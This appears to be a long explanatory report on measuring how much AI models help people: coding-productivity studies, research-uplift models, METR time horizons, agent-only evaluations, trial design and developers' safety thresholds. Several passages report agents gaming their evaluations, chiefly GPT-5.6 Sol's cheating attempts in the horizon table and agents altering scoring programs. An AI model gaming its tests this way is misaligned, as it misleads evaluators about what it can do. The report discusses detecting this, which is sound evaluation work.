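The headline 180% increase in coding activity is the sum of separate estimates of the increase in commits. Demirer and colleagues made these estimates on different people, some who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and others who started using agents in 2025, and nobody has observed a single group of developers whose commits rose by 180%.

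The researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in 2025 may have been using AI privately. People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would inflate its apparent effect. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to two non-AI tools. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, but commits rose 23% after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. A busy period could therefore explain part of the gain from supervised agents, but probably not most of it.

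The developers also differ between rows. The researchers could not calculate a percentage change in releases for developers who had none before adoption, so they left them out, which excluded most of the sample. Those who remained were probably more active than average, and the most active developers had the smallest percentage gains in commits with all three kinds of tool. Supervised agents, for example, raised commits by 62% in the most active quarter of developers and by 217% in the least active. But Demirer and colleagues report that the gains shrink from code to releases at all levels of activity, so the difference in developers is unlikely to be the main explanation.

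#### A model of the bottleneck

They explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing and testing. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage rises by a factor of

G = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly output depends on the earlier stage, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more code can make up for a shortage of human effort. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the equation becomes Amdahl's formula, with θ in place of s and A in place of f.

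The values θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 fit the autocomplete results best and imply a tighter bottleneck than Amdahl's law. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%. Applying the equation five times to autocomplete's 228% rise in lines of code predicts 9% more releases, close to the measured 10%. This match is weak support for the model, because the researchers chose the two values to fit five results. For supervised agents, the same values predict much smaller gains in commits and pull requests than the researchers measured, perhaps because agents also help with those later stages.

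Slow human review is one possible cause of the decline. Another is that AI leads developers to write code they would not otherwise have bothered with, much of which may not be worth releasing. Both causes would produce the same pattern, but if the second is correct, hiring more reviewers would not produce much more useful software.

#### What happened in the app stores

Developers published between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not grow. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps were roughly stable, and downloads of new Chrome extensions continued a decline that began before coding agents arrived.

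These trends have no comparison group, so they can't show how many of the new apps exist because of AI. They also don't show why people ignored so many of the apps. The apps may be poor, or people may not have time for more apps, even good ones. Demirer and colleagues also note that they had barely a year of data from after agents appeared, and that useful software can take time to attract users.

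In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports Demirer's advice to form smaller teams and move people toward merging, releasing and maintaining software. This advice follows from the bottleneck explanation, but the study did not test whether companies that reorganise this way release more software.

AI can also write a large share of code while increasing output only slightly. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes a study that used a classifier to detect AI-written functions in the work of 160,000 developers. The study estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised online code contributions by only 3.6%. Without AI, developers would have written most of those functions themselves.

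### Whether other people can maintain the code

A project that finishes sooner may take more work later if nobody can understand the result. The buoy's software will need changes when the team replaces a sensor, perhaps after the person who wrote it has left. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such changes are harder when AI helped write the code, using 151 developers in two phases. In the first, developers added a feature to a Java program, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, other developers received randomly assigned code from the first phase and had to extend it without AI.

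*Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (Alenezi, 2026), a literature review, reports the main results. AI cut the median time for the first task by 30.7%. In the second phase, developers who inherited code written with AI took about as long as those who inherited code written without it, and the quality of the two groups' work did not differ significantly either. A further analysis suggested that any improvement in quality was small at most and highly uncertain.

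Because the second phase assigned code to developers at random, researchers can attribute a difference in later work to how the code was written. Observational studies like He and colleagues' are weaker evidence for this, since developers may choose easier or safer changes for AI. But finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the two kinds of code are equally easy to maintain. The experiment covered one handover of a small piece of work, whereas problems in a large program may build up over years of changes. It also took place before developers routinely had agents write whole pull requests, when people probably read more of the code they submitted.

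Alenezi's review takes the result to mean that maintainability depends more on code review and testing than on the AI model. That may be true, but comparing code written with and without AI can't establish it. Researchers would also have to vary the amount of code review.

### From merged code to research progress

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much the additional code had increased their research output. He defines a researcher uplift of 2 as a benefit equal to making every researcher twice as fast at everything they do.

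If researchers used to spend half of their time coding and now code eight times as fast, Amdahl's formula gives an uplift of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.78, and the uplift could never exceed 2. But the formula assumes that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If it did, researchers could at most have doubled their code before running out of time for other work, and they would have had no reason to write eight times as much. Kwa therefore infers that additional code must be useful even without a matching increase in other work.

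His simplest model is a standard one in economics, called Cobb–Douglas:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code rises by a factor M and other work stays the same, the uplift is M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, it is √8 ≈ 2.83.

Kwa then varied σ, the elasticity of substitution, which here describes how easily code can replace other research work. He assumed that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research.

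| σ | Coding must be this many times as fast | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, coding must have become enormously faster to explain the eightfold rise, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, coding must have become only moderately faster, and researchers now do more of it. The two effects almost cancel when M is near e² ≈ 7.4, and here M is 8.

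Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.25 doesn't fit this account. In Kwa's model, it would require coding to be about 270 times as fast, with researchers spending less than 2% of their time on coding. The mismatch may arise because the estimate concerns successive stages of software production, and research may be more flexible. Or much of the extra code may be worth less than Kwa's model assumes.

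#### Assumptions and disagreement

The result depends more on β than on σ. Kwa chose β = 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is quite uncertain about it. If researchers spent only a third of their time coding before AI, the uplift would be 8^(1/3) = 2.

The calculation also treats every merged line as equally valuable. When Kwa let AI speed up low-stakes code more than important code, the uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines on tasks that allowed AI (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 gives 4.4, which lowers the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers might also write code of little value because it has become fun or convenient, which would break the assumption that they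 divide their time in the best way.

Nate Rush, who worked on METR's developer trials, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa draws too strong a conclusion from a single measure. Rush says that if AI code is 1.5 times as long as necessary and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. In the simplest model, the uplift would then be √2.5 ≈ 1.6. Rush also questions whether Anthropic counts the right contributors, since some may not be researchers. Kwa considers corrections this large unlikely, and his central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5. This estimate is compatible with Anthropic's statement that AI was far from doubling the company's overall pace of progress, because progress also depends on computing power.

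The eightfold rise comes from a before-and-after comparison with no control group, though both sides treat it as an effect of AI. At He and colleagues' company, a raw increase of 2.09 shrank to 1.46 after they allowed for changes that affected everyone. It is hard to think of a cause other than AI that could explain most of an eightfold rise, but a few years of rapid growth at an AI company could explain some of it.

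Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty with its own records. It could measure how much time researchers spent coding before and after they had AI. It could also draw random samples of old and new code, and ask reviewers who don't know the dates how much each change contributed to the research. If the new changes were worth half as much per line, the increase would be fourfold and the uplift in the simplest model would be 2.

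## Testing AI agents without people as a substitute for trials

Grading samples of old and new code by hand would take weeks, and a trial like Active Site's takes far longer. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's authors, writes in his post for METR that AI companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Evaluators therefore often test the model alone. They connect it to tools such as a web browser and a code editor so it can work as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps, and then score what it produces.

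These tests need no control group, so nobody has to give up AI, and evaluators can give every new release the same tasks. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a typical evaluation, in which an agent makes six attempts at each task, or about 1,000 in all. The attempts could in theory finish in a day, but in practice an evaluation takes at least one or two weeks because software breaks and people have to check suspicious results. That is still much faster than a trial, but it measures only the agent's capability, and somebody has to infer how much the AI would help people.

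### From an agent's score to people's gain

Two agents with the same score can help people by different amounts. Suppose an agent writes working power-control programs for 60 of 100 buoys, and teams without AI do so for 50. If the agent's 60 include all 50 that the teams got right, teams that always pick the better program will get 60 right with the agent's help, an uplift of ten points. If the agent's 60 instead include all 50 that the teams got wrong, those teams will get 100 right, an uplift of 50 points. Teams that can't recognise a working program may gain nothing, or replace their own good programs with bad ones.

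Users may also get worse work from the agent than evaluators do. Evaluators write complete instructions, but a team may forget to mention that the buoy has only one set of batteries. People may also fail to use good advice, as the physicians in Wu and colleagues' trial often did.

Testing an agent alone can also underestimate what people can accomplish with it, because people can correct its mistakes. If a project has ten steps and an agent gets each one right with probability 0.9, it finishes 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of projects. A person who fixes half of the failed steps raises the success rate to 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%, and one who fixes nine out of ten raises it to about 90%. These calculations assume that the steps are independent and that the person never breaks something that worked.

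Supervision takes time, however. If a task takes a person T hours by hand, the agent succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes c hours, then delegating the task takes on average

c + (1 − p) × T

hours of the person's time. It saves time whenever p is greater than c/T. For a three-hour task and an agent that succeeds 46% of the time, the average is 1.87 hours if checking takes 15 minutes, a saving of 38%. If checking takes two hours, the average is 3.62 hours, and the person would do better to work alone. Evaluators could therefore learn a lot by timing how long people need to check an agent's work, which would be much cheaper than a full trial. The formula assumes that the checks are always right and that a failed attempt contains nothing worth keeping.

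### METR's time horizon

The best-known test of agents is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If h is 12 hours and k is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

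The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A success rate of one half can combine tasks the agent always completes with tasks it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks the agent reliably completes can gain more than the average success rate suggests.

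METR's professionals have about five years' experience but are new to the task. An engineer who already knows the project would often be faster, so a two-hour horizon may correspond to much less than two hours of that engineer's work, and the time saved would be smaller too.

#### Why the measure reached its ceiling

To estimate a horizon, METR needs both tasks that a model completes and tasks that it fails. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so a few results at that length can change the estimate a lot. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. These are the last estimates from that collection for three leading models.

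| Model and scoring | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | not usable |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | not usable |

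Lee (2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* and quotes a METR researcher calling the measurement "extremely noisy". METR (2026) considers none of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. Analysis choices also matter more when so few tasks are hard enough. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

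*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is a new METR assessment published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds more open-ended tasks and some that should take people far longer than the original ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information for a time horizon of about one working week for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and the lengths of the new tasks appear to be at least partly estimated rather than timed.

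Evaluators can also avoid a ceiling by choosing a task with no fixed finish. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed, though this estimate is very uncertain. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Beyond its horizon, each model cost more than people for the same improvement. But METR compared people's past work with agents working alone, and a person using an agent might have been cheaper than either.

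### How tidy tasks differ from real work

METR's tasks need clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that these requirements make the time horizon a poor guide to performance in real jobs. He cites METR's own list of differences from real work: its tasks involve no other people or agents, and few of them limit resources or penalize mistakes. A team building a buoy has to agree on a design and share one workshop, and if it seals the housing badly, it cannot fix the seal for six months.

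Records from inside AI companies suggest that the difference is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a task, but Naam says this was thought to explain a factor of ten at most.

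Naam's comparison is good evidence against reading time horizons as hours of real work, but it is weaker evidence about uplift. At OpenAI, agents' success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks on their own in October. By the formula for delegated work, delegating a task saves a researcher time even at that success rate if checking the agent's work takes less than 46% as long as doing the task.

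### Two research projects without a human researcher

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on something closer to a complete project. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data fed to a prediction model have changed since it was trained. Because neither paper was public, agents could not look up the answers or remember them from training.

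In what Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each research question and write a paper. It could spend $3,000 on the model, rent graphics processors for experiments and search the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

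The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' first attempts, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one approach after five hours. The other ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it sought could exist. One reviewer called that conclusion "a huge leap". AI reviewers had found many of the same faults in the drafts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

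Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they might have preferred the approach they had spent months on. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, which could have influenced the study's design. However, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol made similar mistakes when the researchers repeated one of the projects, so the failures were probably not specific to one model or one set of software.

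No person attempted the questions in six days, so we don't know whether a capable researcher would have produced an acceptable paper under the same conditions. The study is evidence that these agents could not replace the authors, but it doesn't show how much the agents could help them. A researcher who read the first day's plan might have told the agent to find a larger dataset or keep an idea it was about to drop. If that had rescued the project, an agent whose two papers were rejected when it worked alone would have provided a large uplift. But the researcher might also have spent more time deciphering the agent's dense writing than its experiments saved. Kirgis and colleagues could test this by giving unpublished questions to comparable research teams and randomly choosing which teams get an agent.

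### What to record besides a pass rate

If an agent can read or alter the program that scores its work, it may pass without doing the task, which is why GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon varied so much with the scoring rules. Evaluators can prevent much of this by keeping the tests out of the agent's reach and reading the logs of suspicious successes. But even hidden tests check only for faults that their designers thought of. The buoy's program might pass every test of battery use but be so badly organised that nobody can replace the sensor. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

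Independent judges can assess qualities that are hard to test automatically, such as whether a research question has really been answered. In METR's November assessment, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Judges need to know the subject and have enough time, but conference reviewers often have neither the knowledge nor the time. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances. If each poor paper has a 10% chance of being accepted, a developer who submits ten has a 65% chance of at least one acceptance.

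Evaluators also need a record of human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. An agent classified the tasks as successes or failures, and OpenAI left out uncertain cases. The figure shows that researchers had not simply handed over the work, but not how much they contributed. An intervention could mean typing "continue" or spending an hour finding the mistake that had stopped the project.

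A useful log would therefore include when each intervention happened, how long it took and what the person supplied. Kirgis and colleagues documented three interventions. They repaired a fault in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by 24 hours, and asked for a more readable draft. None of these supplied a research idea, so readers can tell that the ideas in the papers came from the agents.

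Even unaided success rates can change for reasons other than better models. In OpenAI's November figures, success rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Such a change could affect the overall rate because success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and monitoring went from 20% of tasks to 60%, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% even if the agents stayed the same. Running new models on a fixed sample of old tasks would remove this effect.

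TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that work by OpenAI's agents can look complete but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Evaluators who measure time only until the agent finishes will miss that effort.

### Calibrating benchmarks with periodic trials

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to Righetti. In the Active Site trial that summer, novices with access to AI models completed the core laboratory tasks about as rarely as novices without it.

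Several things could explain the mismatch. A model can outscore experts on very hard questions and still get most of them wrong, since Zhang and colleagues' experts scored only about 22% on virology troubleshooting. A benchmark also supplies the questions, whereas a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it. Finally, a project has many steps, so one good answer isn't enough to complete it.

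Righetti adds that trials may underestimate what a model makes possible, because people learn to use models slowly and other developers may need months to build useful tools on top of them. He would therefore treat a trial as one piece of evidence among several. He proposes running trials twice a year to validate the benchmarks, which would still be used between trials.

Two small trials would provide only a very rough calibration of benchmark scores against uplift. Suppose that in a January trial, a model that scores 60 on a benchmark gives buoy teams two extra weeks of readings, and in a July trial, a model that scores 80 gives them four extra weeks. If uplift rises linearly with the score, a September model that scores 90 should give them five. But if the 95% interval for each trial is three weeks either side of its estimate, the interval for the September forecast runs from about 0.3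 to 9.7 weeks.

Testing several models in each trial would give more data points for calibrating the benchmark against trial results. Righetti notes that adding a model is straightforward once participants have been recruited, though splitting them among more models makes each estimate less precise. The benchmark also has to keep distinguishing between models. If two models both score 99, no calibration can show which one helps people more, and Righetti says models seem to beat most benchmarks within months.

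Righetti's proposal also depends on companies being able to act on a late result. If a trial finds a danger three months after release, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but not on one that people have already downloaded. Righetti accepts the delay only where the risk between trials is tolerable, and he urges companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they need them.

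### When the agent does most of the project

If people only type a goal and accept whatever the agent returns, they succeed as often as the agent does. The uplift is the agent's success rate minus the success rate of people without AI. For example, if the agent completes 40% of projects and novices without AI complete 5%, the uplift is 35 percentage points. In this case, testing the agent could replace the AI group of a trial, but evaluators would still need to measure how often people succeed without AI.

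Testing agents without people can substitute for a trial only if an agent can finish the project on a computer and users state their goals as well as evaluators do. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents questions written by experts. To test cheaply whether the writer's expertise matters, evaluators could ask novices and experts to write instructions for the same project, then run the agent on both sets many times. They could save the instructions and reuse them with every new model. These tests would not measure the help people give after the work starts, so a smaller group of people would have to supervise the agents from beginning to end.

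For experts, the harder problem is estimating what would have happened without AI. The developers METR studied already refused to do some tasks without it, and few people would do a month-long project that way for a study. Timing individual tasks also becomes less useful as agents do more of the work. Infobae reports that by October each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per calendar day. Researchers could randomly assign whole teams to an older or newer agent, so that nobody has to work without AI, and count the projects each team finishes and the hours its members spend on them.

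Evaluators can also look at the progress of a whole organisation, as METR did at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. Staff using the best internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI.

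Computing power limits progress, but the two numbers also differ because they have different baselines. The 1.9 measures the change in pace since October 2025, and Anthropic's staff already used AI before then, while the 12 compares working with AI to working without it. METR also had no similar company without the new models to compare Anthropic with. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

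Even the people who work with an agent may find it hard to say what it contributed. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said they had developed some of those behind GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex. One said that the main idea was his but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. An intervention log could record who suggested the change, but not whether he would soon have found it himself.

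## Deciding whether an effect is large enough to matter

Even if researchers knew exactly how much an AI model contributed to a project, whether that was enough to act on would depend on the action. Suppose a firm calculates that licences, training and checking the model's advice would cost as much as two extra weeks of buoy readings are worth. The firm would then have reason to buy the model for a gain of three weeks, but not for a gain of one. A developer deciding whether a model needs safeguards against misuse would weigh different consequences and might act on a much smaller gain.

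The smallest effect that matters is the one at which the decision changes, which for this firm is two weeks. Evaluators should write it down before they see any results, because afterward they could choose a value that suits the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, recommends setting this value in advance and relating it to the costs, scale and stakes of the work, rather than using general conventions about what counts as a small or large effect.

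For studies of misuse, Vaccaro and colleagues propose a "smallest effect size of safety concern" and give the example of people doing at least five times as well with AI as without it. If more than 20% of people succeed without AI, even a dangerous model cannot raise the success rate fivefold.

### Comparing the whole interval with that value

Here are five invented results from buoy trials, compared with the firm's two weeks.

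| Estimated gain | 95% interval | Significantly different from zero | Compared with two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 3 to 7 | Yes | Clearly above |
| 4 weeks | 1 to 7 | Yes | Undecided |
| 3 weeks | −1 to 7 | No | Undecided |
| 1 week | 0.3 to 1.7 | Yes | Clearly below |
| 0.5 weeks | −0.5 to 1.5 | No | Clearly below |

A report that gave only statistical significance would list both the 3-week and the 0.5-week estimates as "no significant effect". But the interval around the 0.5-week estimate, from −0.5 to 1.5, rules out a gain worth paying for. The interval around the 3-week estimate, from −1 to 7, does not. A true gain of six weeks would fit that result as well as no gain, since both are three weeks from the estimate. The one-week gain is statistically significant, but the firm should not buy the model.

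Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers run an equivalence test before claiming that an effect is negligible. The test checks whether the effect lies between two limits set in advance. At the 5% level, an effect passes the usual version if its whole 90% confidence interval lies between the limits. A safety evaluator may need only the upper limit, because a model that hinders attackers does not add to the danger.

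The same data can lead to different conclusions depending on the smallest effect that matters. In the Active Site trial, the ratio of success rates had a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The effect was clearly too small if the smallest ratio that matters is five, but the trial was inconclusive if that ratio is two.

Even a clear result from a single trial may overstate the effect. *Principles and Guidelines* cites research in the social and behavioural sciences in which repeat studies typically found effects less than half as large as the originals. If the five-week gain in the table shrank by half, it would still exceed two weeks, but only just. Effects shrink partly because journals prefer to publish striking results, so the effect should shrink less if the trial's researchers had promised to publish whatever they found.

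Evaluators also need to decide beforehand what they will do if the result is inconclusive. The firm might buy licences for three months and collect more data. A developer might treat a possible danger as a real one, accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangers. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had "critical" capabilities, the higher of OpenAI's two risk levels. The evidence concerned what the model could do rather than how much it helped people, but the same trade-off applies.

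### The thresholds developers use

AI companies publish thresholds at which they promise or recommend stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives two ways for its models to reach the threshold for automated AI research. The models could fully substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost. Or AI progress could undergo "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

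- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect.
- The new rate is also double the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without significant contributions from AI.
- It is plausible that the doubling is substantially attributable to automated research or engineering, as opposed to factors such as more staff or computing power.
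- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as would normally take two. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and better methods together normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, the doubled rate would produce about an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). An 18-fold gain would be only log 18/log 9 ≈ 1.3 times the normal rate.

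Doubling the rate of progress also differs from doubling researchers' productivity, as Anthropic (2026) clarified in April after readers pointed out that the earlier wording was ambiguous. Kwa estimates that AI benefited Anthropic's researchers about as much as working 2.5 times as fast would, but that alone doesn't establish that the company has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) says that the company's internal measures did not show a "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" and that the model was far from able to substitute for Anthropic's researchers. The company reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July.

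METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release and considered whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research, or whether this model would make it do so. Anthropic reports that external testing was consistent with its own conclusion. But METR said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so progress could be above or below a threshold of two. METR's baseline was October 2025, when staff already used AI, so it differs from the baseline in Anthropic's policy. If AI had already raised the pace by 10% by then, progress would be about 2.1 times as fast as research without AI (1.9 × 1.1). Even then, Anthropic would have to judge how much of the doubling came from AI and whether the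 trend would continue.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets a "High" level, which requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" level, which also requires them during development. The next table compares some wording from the two companies' policies.

| Threshold | What the model must do | Who it helps | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | "Significantly help" | People with basic technical backgrounds | No date given |
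| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise | A well-resourced team | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, known biological or chemical threats (High) | Provide "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement (High) | Match the effect of a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" for everyone | OpenAI's researchers | Their 2024 baseline |
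| OpenAI, AI self-improvement (Critical, one of two tests) | Produce a new generation's improvement in a fifth of the time, for several months | OpenAI | Progress in 2024 |

### Which terms researchers can measure

Researchers can measure whether work takes a fifth of the time, or whether a cost is within a factor of five, once they agree on what to time and what to count as equivalent work. Showing that the rate of progress has doubled requires an agreed measure of AI capabilities and an estimate of what the rate would have been without AI. Both are difficult to produce, but people can check and criticise them.

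With a dated baseline, researchers know which tools the control group should have. It also keeps small increases from one model to the next from adding up unnoticed. But OpenAI's 2021 baseline is hard to recreate in 2026 because search engines and websites have changed. If the control group uses today's search engines with AI summaries, a trial may understate the model's effect relative to that baseline.

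Company promises that use words like "significantly", "meaningful", "plausible" and "substantially" depend on judgement. A trial can estimate how many more novices finish a harmless proxy task with AI, but it can't settle whether five extra successes per 100 people count as significant help. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that companies also test these promises with different tasks and scoring, so their results are hard to compare.

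Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem in February 2026, when it wrote that ruling out an earlier threshold for AI research required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that models now get the maximum score on Anthropic's autonomy tests, leaving the company to decide on "vibes". His criticism of the tests is fair, because a test that every new model passes can't show how far a model is from a higher threshold. It applies less to measurements of the company's rate of progress, which have no maximum score.

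Companies have a reason not to put exact numbers in a policy. Anthropic says AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations will be decisive, and a number that suits one proxy task may be meaningless for another. But a company could keep the policy's wording general and publish a number, with its reasons, before each evaluation. People could then dispute the number before they knew whether the model had passed.

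### How long a result lasts

Suppose a model is worth buying only if it saves at least two weeks, and a trial finds a gain of one week, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.7 weeks. The model is clearly not worth buying. But if better models and more practice then add 0.2 weeks to the gain every month, the top of the interval will reach two weeks after a month and a half, and the estimate will reach it after five months. Collecting readings at sea takes six months, so the conclusion could be out of date before the researchers publish it.

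As long as gains keep growing, a finding that a model clearly helps enough to matter will stay true longer than a finding that it doesn't. But gains can shrink if the control group's free tools improve faster than the model. A report should therefore name the developments that would make its result obsolete, such as a much better model or a new AI feature in ordinary search engines.

Vaccaro and colleagues, like Righetti, would use benchmarks between trials, but their formula combines several benchmark scores to predict a new model's uplift. Researchers would run a new trial when the predicted uplift passes a level set in advance. However, two or three trials are too few to reliably estimate how much weight to give each of five benchmarks.

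Researchers also have to choose whether to estimate the benefit to today's users or to more skilled future users. A firm that renews its licences every year should study its own staff with ordinary training. A developer about to release a model that people can download and keep should care more about what users will achieve after a year of practice. Vaccaro and colleagues list several things that could increase the benefit later, including user training, better software around the model, more computing power for each answer and further training of the model on a specialised subject.

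A trial could estimate uplift both with and without extra preparation by giving half of its AI teams specialised software and a month of training. But *Principles and Guidelines* notes that detecting a difference in uplift between two kinds of user takes about four times as many participants as detecting the overall effect. Most researchers would do better to choose one question for the main trial and explore the other with a few highly trained teams.

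### A complete study plan for the buoy

The following plan is for a large firm deciding whether to buy a model for its engineering teams. It tests whether access to one fixed version of the model gives four-person teams at least two more weeks of usable ocean sensor readings, out of 26 weeks, than their usual tools do. The participants are engineers and marine scientists who have never built an ocean sensor.

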